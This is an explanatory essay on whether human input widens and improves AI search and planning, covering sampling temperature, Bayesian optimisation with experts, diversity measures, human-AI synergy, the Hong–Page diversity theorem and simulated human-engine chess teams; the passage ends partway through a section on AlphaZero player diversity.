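# Whether human input diversifies AI search and planning

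## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

In artificial intelligence, search means generating and testing candidate solutions, such as moves, recipes, words or proofs, to find a good one. Planning is search over sequences of actions, where each choice changes which choices remain. Search programs can settle too early on one region of the possibilities and keep refining what they found there. One proposed remedy is to add people, who bring different knowledge and habits and so might look elsewhere. The question is whether this widens the search in a way that improves the result, or only adds noise and cost. This is hard to answer because almost anything widens a search, including random choices, and a person working with a strong program can share in good results without having contributed to them.

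### How a search gets stuck

Suppose a baker can set the sugar in a cake at any of nine levels, and the cakes would score 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 6 out of ten. The baker learns a score only by baking. Starting at level 2, the baker tries the levels on either side, moves to the better one if it improves the cake, and repeats. The baker stops at level 3, which scores 6, because the levels on either side score lower. Level 3 is called a local optimum, and it is worse than level 8, which scores 9.

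To get from step 3 to step 8, a baker has to bake at steps 4, 5 and 6, making three cakes worse than the current one with no assurance that a better one will follow. This is the drawback of exploration (trying unfamiliar options) compared with exploitation (refining the best option so far). A baker with only three cakes left to bake should probably stay at step 3.

The result depends heavily on the starting point, or seed. Under the baker's rule, five of the nine possible seeds lead to step 3 and the other four lead to step 8. If a friend says "start at step 7" and the cakes improve, the friend has helped. But a random seed would have reached step 8 four times in nine, so the friend deserves credit only for improving on those odds.

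### Engines, optimisers and language models

An engine is a program that chooses moves in chess or Go, usually by planning. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works back to the move with the best prospects. Stockfish, among the strongest chess engines, works this way. AlphaZero also searches a tree, but it uses learned networks to suggest moves and score positions, as Ciancarini and Pareschi explain in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). It learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Self-play frees a program from human habits but can create others, because the program gets little practice in lines that neither copy of it favours.

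Bayesian optimisation suits problems where every trial is expensive, such as tuning a chemical process. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a loop that starts with a few initial trials. The method fits a statistical model to the results, uses the model to score untested settings, tries the top-scoring one, and fits the model again. A setting's score usually increases with the model's uncertainty about it as well as with its predicted quality, so the optimiser already explores before any person is involved.

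A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three tokens become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2, and 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer every time.

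Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects correctness in four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. On some questions the model was right at temperature zero and did steadily worse as the temperature rose. On others it was wrong at zero, and the success rate rose to a peak at some higher temperature before falling. A model that is wrong at zero is stuck, like the baker at step 3, and randomness lets it try other answers. Randomness can also do harm where one slip ruins the result. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, trace the loss of accuracy in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens drawn at sensitive positions.

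### What a person can add

"Human input" covers several kinds of contribution, because people can enter these searches at different points. A person may supply new candidates. In the tutorial's version of human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimisation, an expert can reject everything the optimiser proposes and suggest another setting. Most people have this kind of contribution in mind when they say that humans diversify a search.

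A person may instead mark out a narrower region. In *HapBO* (2026), an expert on one cortical task says that the top row and the two outer columns of an array usually work best. Before the first trial, a language model turns this into a prior, a statement of where good settings probably lie. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) has experts name promising ranges. Its example keeps one variable between 0.1 and 0.7 and another between 0.5 and 0.9, which is 24% of the space if both run from 0 to 1. This restricts only the pairs of settings that experts compare, and the optimiser can still go outside it. Such help reduces diversity, at least at first, so a study that measured only spread would count it as a failure even if it improved the result.

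The person may also choose among existing candidates. The selector is the person or program that chooses between the human's proposal and the machine's. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes chains of collaborative coding in which replacing the human selector with an AI made the results no worse, as long as a person still wrote the instructions. If an experiment combines these contributions, we cannot tell which of them are useful.

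### Measuring the spread

Youngblood and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty, which is a property of one item, with diversity, which is a property of a set. They cite a brainstorming study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Unassisted ideas were all unique, while 94% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT had overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

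The simplest measure of diversity is the share of candidates that are unique. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, used it in a game where players guess a hidden word and learn how close in meaning each guess came. On average, 86% of the guesses in a game were unique when one person played alone, 37% when only AI played, and 58% in mixed groups. The mixed groups scored best, even though people playing alone made a larger share of unique guesses. Diversity is useful only if it raises the quality of the final result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique words may capture neither novelty nor usefulness. The measure also gives "violin, viola, cello" the same score as "violin, harbour, tax", although the second list is more varied.

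Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding turns a text into a point in a space of many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, so researchers can measure how widely the points spread. Most use the mean distance between pairs of points. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such measures on datasets that varied in a controlled way in how many groups there were, how evenly the items filled them and how far apart the groups lay. Several alternatives beat mean distance on all three.

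A more serious difficulty is that the distances can reflect wording. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems used the same approach. After light rewording, solutions that used the same approach were further apart on the usual measures than solutions that used different approaches.

One can instead count families of solutions. *NoveltyBench* (2025) does this for general text, using a classifier trained on human judgements of which outputs amount to the same thing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does it for 80 competition problems. Four frontier models from early 2026 got between 95% and 100% of the answers right, but when asked for several methods they produced 110, 151, 152 and 184 valid strategies, against 217 in the human reference set. The comparison favours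 the humans, because their set pools the solutions of a whole online community, while each model had one query per problem. But even after three runs on a subset of 20 problems, the strongest model had found only 39 of the 55 reference strategies.

To count families, a judge must decide where one ends and the next begins, and a high count may have no value. Lee and colleagues found that sets of candidates covering more approaches succeeded more often for the same number of samples. But training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could carry them out.

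If a partner's job is to cover the program's failures, we need to measure whether the two fail on the same problems. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate solvers often agree by chance. Two independent solvers that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of problems (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, which corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus chance agreement. Two solvers with the same 90% accuracy that agree on 91% of problems would score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, while independent solvers would score zero.

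Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which Goel and colleagues correct in their version. Error consistency also needs problems with known answers, which excludes much design work. Embedding distance can't replace it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 703 pairs of models and found that correlated failure, corrected for chance, was almost the same among the pairs furthest apart in meaning (0.139) as among the closest (0.141).

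### Augmentation and synergy

Whether human input improves the result is a separate question from whether it increases spread, and the answer depends on the baseline. Let P be performance on some agreed measure, H the human and A the AI. Augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H), the team's gain over the person alone. Synergy is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the team's gain over whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose that out of 100 problems a person solves 60, an AI solves 80, and the two together solve 72. Augmentation is +12 and synergy is −8, so the team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

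A team can do worse than its stronger member if it chooses badly between its members' answers. Suppose an AI solves 80 of 100 problems and a person solves 10 of the 20 it misses. If the team always chose the correct answer when either had it, it would solve 90. If it accepted the person's correct answer on only 4 of those 10 and overruled the AI on 12 problems the AI had right, it would solve 72. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for synergy in yes-or-no judgements. These conditions depend on whether either party can spot and correct the other's errors, which is why a weaker partner can still help.

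Positive augmentation with negative synergy is also the usual finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, found the same pattern among mostly older systems. Results vary enormously between experiments, and the tasks cover many kinds of decision and creative work, so the averages do not establish what happens in a search. The sign of the synergy can also change as machines improve, as in freestyle chess, where people and engines play as teams. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so for the rest we cannot tell whether the team beat the AI.

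### Four comparisons

AI alone is the minimum baseline, but it is not enough, because a human contribution may help simply by being different from what the program was about to do. Youngblood and colleagues describe a coordination game in which bots that added a little randomness from the centre of a network helped human groups get out of dead ends, while noisier bots did not. A study therefore also needs a matched-noise control, which replaces the human's contribution with random variation that is similar in size and uses similar resources.

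A fair test should also compare human input with random noise from well-tuned temperature settings, because an AI left at its default temperature is a weak baseline. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mix of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, and that much of the advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples.

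If the benefit comes from mixing two kinds of searcher, a second AI model might provide it more cheaply than people do. Li and colleagues tested this, and also tested whether adding noise would help. Changing the temperature of the AI-only groups made their guesses somewhat more varied but did not improve their scores. Groups that mixed Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8 points, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 64.1 for GPT-5.1 alone. Groups of people and Gemini averaged 87.8. Adding a second model to Gemini therefore produced about a third of the gain that adding people did, and on this task the rest looks like a human contribution.

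The choice of second model matters because some models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. It also finds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

The remaining baseline is an AI given extra computing that costs as much as the human, and it may be the hardest to beat. If a model solves a problem with probability P on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − P)^K. At P = 0.05, twenty attempts succeed 64% of the time and sixty attempts 95%. A person whose fee would have paid for the additional forty attempts therefore has to beat 95%. Every game in Li and colleagues' experiment had 100 guesses, whoever played, so the comparison controls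 for the number of guesses but not for cost. The participants earned $9 an hour, which would presumably buy an AI-only group many more guesses.

Research on teams of AI agents suggests how much controlling for compute can matter. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), one agent matched or beat five team designs across three model families when both sides had the same budget of thinking tokens, unless the single agent used its context too poorly. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found that a team's lead of 0.015 was not statistically significant when both sides made the same number of model calls, and that the two sides tied when the team had two to three times as much compute.

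Part of the reason is overhead. *PACE* (2026) calculates the tokens available for reasoning in each call by subtracting every agent's instructions and message history from the total budget, then dividing by the number of agents times the number of rounds. With 12,000 tokens, three agents, two rounds and 1,000 tokens of overhead per agent, each call has 1,500 tokens left for reasoning, while a single agent would have 11,000. Adding a person also adds overhead, because the system has to explain candidates to them and wait for their replies.

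Extra computing helps little, however, when the program almost never generates the right candidate by itself. At P = 0.001, going from twenty attempts to sixty raises the chance of success only from 2% to 6%, and at P = 0 no number of attempts will succeed. If people have something to add that buying more samples cannot replace, it should show up on problems like these.

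## What theory predicts about a weaker but different partner

A person who is worse than a program at some task can still improve the program's search. Whether that happens depends on how the two combine their work. They can average their estimates, choose between their moves, or start the program's search from the person's ideas.

### Averaging two estimates

Search programs estimate quantities, such as the value of a position or the likely yield of a recipe, and a team can average the program's estimate with a person's. Suppose the true value is 10 and the AI's estimate is 11. If the person says 8, the average is 9.5 and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, even though the person was twice as far off as the AI. If the person says 7, the average is 9 and the squared error is still 1. If the person says 13, the average is 12 and the squared error rises to 4.

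The estimates 7 and 13 are equally bad, but 7 lies on the other side of the truth from the AI's estimate, so the two errors partly cancel. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, express this as an identity. Each estimate's error is its distance from the average estimate plus the error of the average estimate itself. If we square this and take the mean over all the estimates, the cross terms vanish, because distances from an average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

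squared error of the average = mean squared error − spread,

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. Paired with the AI's 11, both 7 and 13 give a mean squared error of 5. The spread is 4 with the 7 and only 1 with the 13, which leaves squared errors of 1 and 4.

Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' mean squared error. Synergy is a stricter standard, because the team has to beat its better member. When neither party is biased and their errors are independent, a plain average beats the AI only if the person's typical error (the standard deviation) is less than √3, or about 1.7, times the AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.3.

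A team can accept a weaker partner than this if it gives the partner less weight. Suppose a person's typical error is twice the AI's and independent of it. Compared with using the AI alone, a plain average raises the mean squared error by 25%, but giving the person a weight of 20% lowers it by 20%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 or more, the best weight for this person is zero. Krogh and Vedelsby note more generally that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that it is best ignored.

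They also found that extra spread can come with larger individual errors. They trained five neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function, then repeated this while withholding a different 40 examples from each network. Withholding examples makes the networks disagree more, but tends to make each one less accurate. The error of their average was about the same, and in other set-ups it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

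Disagreement can also show where to gather data, even if the partner's estimates are poor. A squared error cannot be negative, so the identity implies that the mean squared error is at least as large as the spread. The estimates 11 and 8 have a spread of 2.25, so their mean squared error is at least 2.25 whatever the true value is. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. At each step they took 800 random inputs and added the one on which the networks disagreed most, and the networks learned better than they did from random examples. By the same logic, a person's disagreement with an optimiser could show where an expensive trial is worth running, even if the optimiser is usually right.

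### Choosing between two moves

A team can't average two chess moves, so a selector has to pick one. Suppose the person and the AI disagree in a share d of positions, and that the person is right in a share q of those and the AI in the rest. The selector takes the person's move with probability t when it is right and with probability f when it is wrong. Compared with the AI playing alone, the team gains a position each time the selector takes a right move from the person, which happens in a share dqt of positions. It loses one each time the selector takes a wrong move from the person, which happens in a share d(1−q)f. The net gain is therefore

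d[qt − (1−q)f].

With d = 0.2, t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × (0.28 − 0.18) = +0.02 when q is 0.4. If the AI improves until q is 0.02, the gain with the same selector is 0.2 × (0.014 − 0.294) = −0.056. The person's proposals now make the team worse, even though the selector is as good as before at distinguishing right proposals from wrong ones.

The gain is positive only if t/f is greater than (1−q)/q. The table shows how this requirement grows with d fixed at 0.2. The AI's lead is its accuracy minus the person's, which equals d(1−2q).

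| q | AI's lead | Gain at t = 0.7, f = 0.3 | Gain with a perfect selector | t/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | +0.02 | +0.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 | +0.06 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.04 | +0.02 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 0.192 | −0.056 | +0.004 | 49 |

At q = 0.02, a selector that takes 70% of the person's right moves can take at most 1.4% of the wrong ones before the team does worse than the AI alone. Even a perfect selector would gain only four positions in a thousand. A team that always plays the AI's move has t = f = 0 and a gain of zero, so a mediocre selector with a strong AI does best by never overriding it.

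The formula also explains the team in the previous section that solved 72 problems when its AI alone solved 80. If the person there solves 60 of the 100 problems, including 10 that the AI misses, then only the person is right on 10 problems and only the AI is right on 30. The team sided with the person on 4 of the 10 and on 12 of the 30, which is 40% both times. It could not tell good human answers from bad ones, so it solved eight fewer problems than the AI alone.

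The formula counts every position equally, which may undervalue the person's contribution. If people mostly correct blunders and the mistakes they introduce are mostly small, they could help even when q is low. With q = 0.02 and the same selector, however, the average correction would have to gain 21 times as much as the average mistake loses. The formula also leaves out what happens after the move. A move that is best for a strong player may be a poor choice if a weaker partner has to follow it up, so the strongest judge of moves is not always the best selector for a team. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) raise this problem for chess teams in *Modeling the Centaur*. In their simulations, the realistic selectors stopped producing synergy once one partner was much stronger than the other.

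### Starting the search from human ideas

A bad seed usually does less harm than a bad move, which can lose a game. The program improves every seed, scores the results and keeps the best, so as long as the scores are reliable, a bad seed only wastes some computing time.

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also applies to seeds. If each seed has an independent chance p of landing in the region that leads to the best solution, the chance that at least one of n seeds succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^n. This chance is 63% for 1,000 random seeds at p = 0.001 and 64% for 20 human seeds at p = 0.05. In this example, 20 human seeds can replace 1,000 random ones even though each human seed has a 95% chance of failing.

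One human seed with a 5% chance of success is as likely to succeed as about 51 random seeds together, each with a 0.1% chance, since solving (1−0.001)^m = 1−0.05 gives m = ln(0.95)/ln(0.999) ≈ 51. When both probabilities are small, m is close to their ratio. The human seed also needs one run of the optimiser, so a team should pay for the person's time only if it costs less than about 50 runs. That is about $5 per seed if a run costs ten cents, and about $5,000 if a run is a laboratory experiment costing $100. Human seeds are therefore most valuable where trials are expensive, and lose value as computing gets cheaper.

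In this example, people help by narrowing the search. Their twenty seeds near promising regions probably cover less of the space than a thousand random ones, and do as well only because each is fifty times as likely to succeed. But if experts share a mistaken belief about where good solutions lie, p may be lower for their seeds than for random ones, or even zero.

Shared beliefs make human seeds less valuable even when the beliefs are right on average, because the seeds are then not independent. If all 20 people suggest the same thing, the chance of success is 5% instead of 64%. Less extremely, people might have p = 0.1 on half of all problems and no chance on the other half. The average is still 0.05, but 20 seeds now succeed only 44% of the time, and each is worth about 29 random seeds instead of 51. *Group Size and Parallelism Effects in Tasks with Heterogeneous Levels of Difficulty* models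 groups this way, counting a task as done if at least one member can do it and letting the chance of failure vary by task. Random seeds on a given problem are independent by construction, an advantage that does not show up in average success rates.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Seeding treats each attempt separately. A team can also search in relay, with each member starting where the previous one got stuck. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, tested both methods in simulations and with people, and found that which one works better depends on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity. The best-known theoretical argument for diversity, from Hong and Page (2004) in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, concerns relay search.

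Their theorem describes a finite set of solutions, each with a value, and a pool of solvers. A solver is a rule that leads from any starting solution to a stopping point. The premises are:

- A solver never stops at a worse solution than the one it started from, and running it again from its stopping point changes nothing.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best one, some solver in the pool moves away from it.
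- One solver has a higher average result than all the others.

A group stops only where all its members are stuck. Suppose that solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ < N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than the best N₁ of another N randomly drawn solvers.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 moves only from a to b and from c to d, solver 2 only from b to c, and solver 3 only from a to b. Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 0.75 and the others score 0.6875. Starting from a, any number of copies of solver 1 will stop at b. But solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move to d. In this example,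 adding the weaker solver 2 lets the team reach d, the best solution, from every starting point, for a score of 1.

Romaniega adds that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1. That is true if only reaching d counts as success. But solvers 2 and 3 together have an average value of 0.8125, which is higher than solver 1's.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and nearly trivial once corrected. It was false because it allowed two solutions to have equal value, so solvers could satisfy the third premise by moving back and forth between them without ever improving. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the premises then amount to assuming that the best solver sometimes fails and the whole pool together always succeeds, so the pool unsurprisingly does better.

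Thompson illustrates the proof with a die that has one solver on each face. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce all six solvers, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly produce more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best" group consists of fifty copies of it, which do no better than one. The proof therefore compares the full pool with a single solver. Thompson argues that this comparison doesn't apply to hiring people, because applicants don't come in identical copies and ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall.

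Hong and Page had acknowledged part of this in their paper. They described the identical "best" solvers as an artefact of the finite version, and wrote that in a more general version, under reasonable conditions, the best solvers would be similar but not necessarily identical.

The premise that extra copies add nothing fits some software better than it fits people. A deterministic engine run twice on the same position with the same settings will choose the same move. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero violates the premise, because its second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Romaniega shows that the theorem's guarantee fails if extra copies help, and also builds a version without copies in which ability beats diversity.

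Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 solutions with random values between 0 and 100 on a circle. Each solver had three step sizes of up to 12 places and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers working in relay averaged 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. With groups of twenty, the gap shrank from about two points to one.

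Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Thompson's maximally diverse groups scored below the median of 200 random groups, though they should have done best if diversity were the cause. Randomness can also help groups in the simulations in *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), where groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution sometimes outperformed groups whose members always copied the best one.

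In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) defend the simulation. In their replication, random groups beat the best groups on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. They also report, against Thompson, that some diverse groups regularly outperform random ones. They accept that the theorem needs a condition about ties, but consider it easy to add. This answers the charge that the theorem is false, but not that it is trivial. Romaniega strengthens the triviality charge by pointing out that, under the same premises, a large enough random group will always find the best solution and unanimously agree on it, which few people would believe of a real group.

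Grim and colleagues also found the simulation's main limitation. Every value on the circle is random, so step sizes that work well on one landscape are no more likely than others to work well on the next, and the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When the researchers smoothed the landscapes so that nearby solutions had similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best solvers usually won. Other changes, such as a different way of working together or a larger set of solving methods, also affected which kind of group won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about whether or when diversity beats ability. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws the modest lesson that picking the best individuals doesn't necessarily produce the best team.

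The small range of ability in the simulation may matter even more for a person working with a strong program. In a run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The random group's members were on average only 1.5 points weaker than the best group's, so we can learn little from the result about a much weaker partner.

In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz (2023) built a model without copies in which ability and diversity can vary separately. Each problem can be solved through some of 20 skills, and harder problems allow fewer of them. In one example, the two members of a stronger pair have the same two skills at strength 0.5, while a weaker pair has four different skills between them at strength 0.4. On the hardest problems, which only one skill can solve, the weaker pair succeeds 8% of the time and the stronger pair 7.5%.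 On the easiest, which any skill can solve, the weaker pair succeeds 87% of the time and the stronger pair 94%. Diversity helps most on hard problems in this example, but its advantage is small.

In earlier research on human groups, however, diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more on difficult technical problems, according to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* The two findings are compatible if weaker members have no useful skill for many technical problems, because a different approach with no chance of success adds nothing.

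Researchers now apply Hong and Page's work to mixed groups of people and AI. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, cite it as evidence that diversity can beat individual strength, but add that too much diversity creates friction and lowers performance. The theorem excludes friction because a solver in a relay can never make the current solution worse. In the selector formula, this means the group always accepts improvements and never accepts mistakes, so t = 1 and f = 0. A mathematics program with a reliable proof checker can come close to this when deciding whether to accept a finished proof. A chess team usually can't, because the person and the engine disagree about whether the person's move is an improvement.

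## Simulated teams of human-like and self-taught chess programs

Researchers can measure how much a selector helps in chess by having a program take the human's role and playing thousands of games. Shoresh and Loewenstein did this with two programs, Maia and Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Maia learned only from human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced it as a model of how people at a given skill level play, including their mistakes. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero that learned only by self-play.

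### The same two moves, different selectors

Both programs propose a move in every position, and a selector picks one if they differ. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired a Maia modelled on players rated 1900, a strong amateur level, with a Leela network of almost the same strength. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, limited to its shallowest search, playing both sides of 500 openings. A win scored one point and a draw half a point.

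The table gives the average score per game. The last column converts the scores into Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

| Who chooses when Maia and Leela disagree | Score | Approximate Elo gain over Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela plays alone) | 0.3515 | −35 |
| Nobody (Maia plays alone) | 0.3995 | 0 |
| A coin toss | between the two above | below 0 |
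| Stockfish 14, shallowest search | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Stockfish 14, best result from deeper searches | 0.501 | +70 |
| A learned selector | 0.5435 | +100 |
| An approximate oracle | 0.799 | +310 |

The coin toss is the closest thing in this experiment to a matched-noise control. It picks at random between the same two programs when they disagree, so the team still mixes human-like and self-taught moves but has no information about which move is better. The selector formula predicts that a coin toss will score halfway between the two members, at about 0.376, and the actual score also fell between them. Mixing the two styles therefore added nothing by itself, and the gains in the lower rows came from choosing well between the programs' moves.

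But the coin toss replaces only the selector, so it doesn't show whether it matters that Maia is human-like. Testing that would require pairing Leela with a second self-taught network as strong as Maia and using the same selectors, which Shoresh and Loewenstein did not try. Their result shows that a team of two different programs can beat the better of the two, but this might also be possible if neither program were human-like.

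Stockfish 14 rated the moves proposed by Maia and Leela and chose the one with the higher rating. Making Stockfish a much stronger player barely improved its choices. At search depth 15, it would have scored 0.942 against this opponent by playing its own moves, but no version scored more than 0.501 when choosing between Maia's and Leela's. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because sometimes neither program proposes a good move. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute part of it to the "curse of knowledge", since two weaker players have to follow up the moves that Stockfish picks.

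The learned selector avoids this problem because it learned from the team's own results. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played out both moves, with the current selector choosing between the programs for the rest of the game, and trained the next selector on the outcomes. The selector receives only the board position, not the two proposed moves, so it has to learn which program does better in which kind of position.

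Its choices do not follow a simple rule. The researchers trained a selector that used a weighted sum of each position's features, such as material, available attacks and the king's freedom to move, and it chose the same program every time. A deep network that combined the same features in more complicated ways scored 0.47. A person managing such a team with a rule like "trust the engine in tactical positions" would probably gain little.

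### When one partner is much stronger

The researchers then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks. They also strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. In the team whose members were closest in strength, both Stockfish and the learned selector still produced synergy, and Stockfish now did better. Neither produced synergy in the other two teams, as the selector formula would predict.

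The oracle's results showed that even the most unequal team could still improve considerably. The oracle plays out each proposed move to the end of the game against the actual opponent, with the stronger teammate making the team's remaining choices, and picks the move that leads to the better result. It rarely chose the weaker partner's moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that most of the gain comes from a small number of high-impact decisions, which selectors miss because they are so rare.

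When good switches are this rare, even a low rate of bad ones can cancel the gain, as in the selector formula. Another problem is that very few of the learned selector's training examples show the weaker partner being right.

I would be cautious, however, about reading the oracle's score as the amount that a human-like partner could add.

The oracle is given this particular opponent's replies in advance, so it can choose a bad move just because Stockfish happens to blunder after it. It would have this advantage when choosing between any two playable moves, including two proposed by Leela alone. Without a comparison to that Leela-only case, the score of 0.799 doesn't separate the value of Maia's ideas from the value of knowing Stockfish's replies.

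### A stand-in person and an engine without search

Maia resembles people only in part. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Maia models predict 51.6% of human moves on a standard test and that their successor, Maia-3, predicts 57.1%. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested their Maia for some documented human habits. It captured, gave check and castled more often than Leela, as people tend to. People also tend to avoid moving pieces backwards, but Maia did this no less often than Leela.

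Unlike people, Maia also played without looking ahead. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a model built on Maia-3 access to Stockfish's evaluations of the likely moves. For online blitz players rated above 3000, the share of moves it predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. A model without search therefore misses some of the calculation that very strong players do, and a strong human partner might contribute moves that Maia would not.

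An experiment with real players supports the curse-of-knowledge explanation and also shows how misleading simulated people can be. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) had 20 players finish 600 games from positions where a move had just been chosen for them. The move was either the one Stockfish rated highest or the one that a model of players at that rating predicted would lead to the best result. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the second kind of move.

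The researchers had picked positions where their simulations predicted an advantage of at least 20% in win rate over Stockfish's move for players of every rating. The actual advantage was more than 35% for the weakest players and absent for the strongest. In randomly chosen positions, the simulated advantage was only a little over 2% for players rated 800 and about 0.3% for those rated 2400. The curse of knowledge may therefore have little effect on win rates in ordinary positions, at least when the selector intervenes only once.

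Leela was also handicapped, because it played without search. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero loses about 1,000 Elo points without search. With search and a newer network, Leela has beaten Stockfish in computer tournaments (Monroe and colleagues). A 1900-rated player is therefore much further below a full-strength engine than Maia was below the Leela it could still help. However, a real centaur player can examine several lines with the engine before deciding, which this simulated team could not do.

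Each learned selector was also specific to its two team members and their opponent. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) found a similar limit in strong engines built to share a game with a weaker Maia. Some of these engines also worked with a Maia of a different rating, but they failed with radically different partners.

### Variety without people

In 2023, Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether machines could supply a team with players that see different things. They trained AlphaZero as a team of ten players within one network. One, called player 0, trained only to win, while the other nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. The formula multiplies this bonus by 1 − (D/L)³, where D is the distance between the two styles and L is a target. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target and negative beyond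 it, which discourages players from playing worse just to be different.

The team then tried five sets of puzzles, several chosen because they confuse computers. Each player searched separately, and a selector chose among the answers using the players' estimates of their positions. The table gives the percentage solved. With a perfect selector, a puzzle is solved if any player solved it.

| Puzzle set (number of puzzles) | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, practical selector | Team, perfect selector | Stockfish 15 |
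|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

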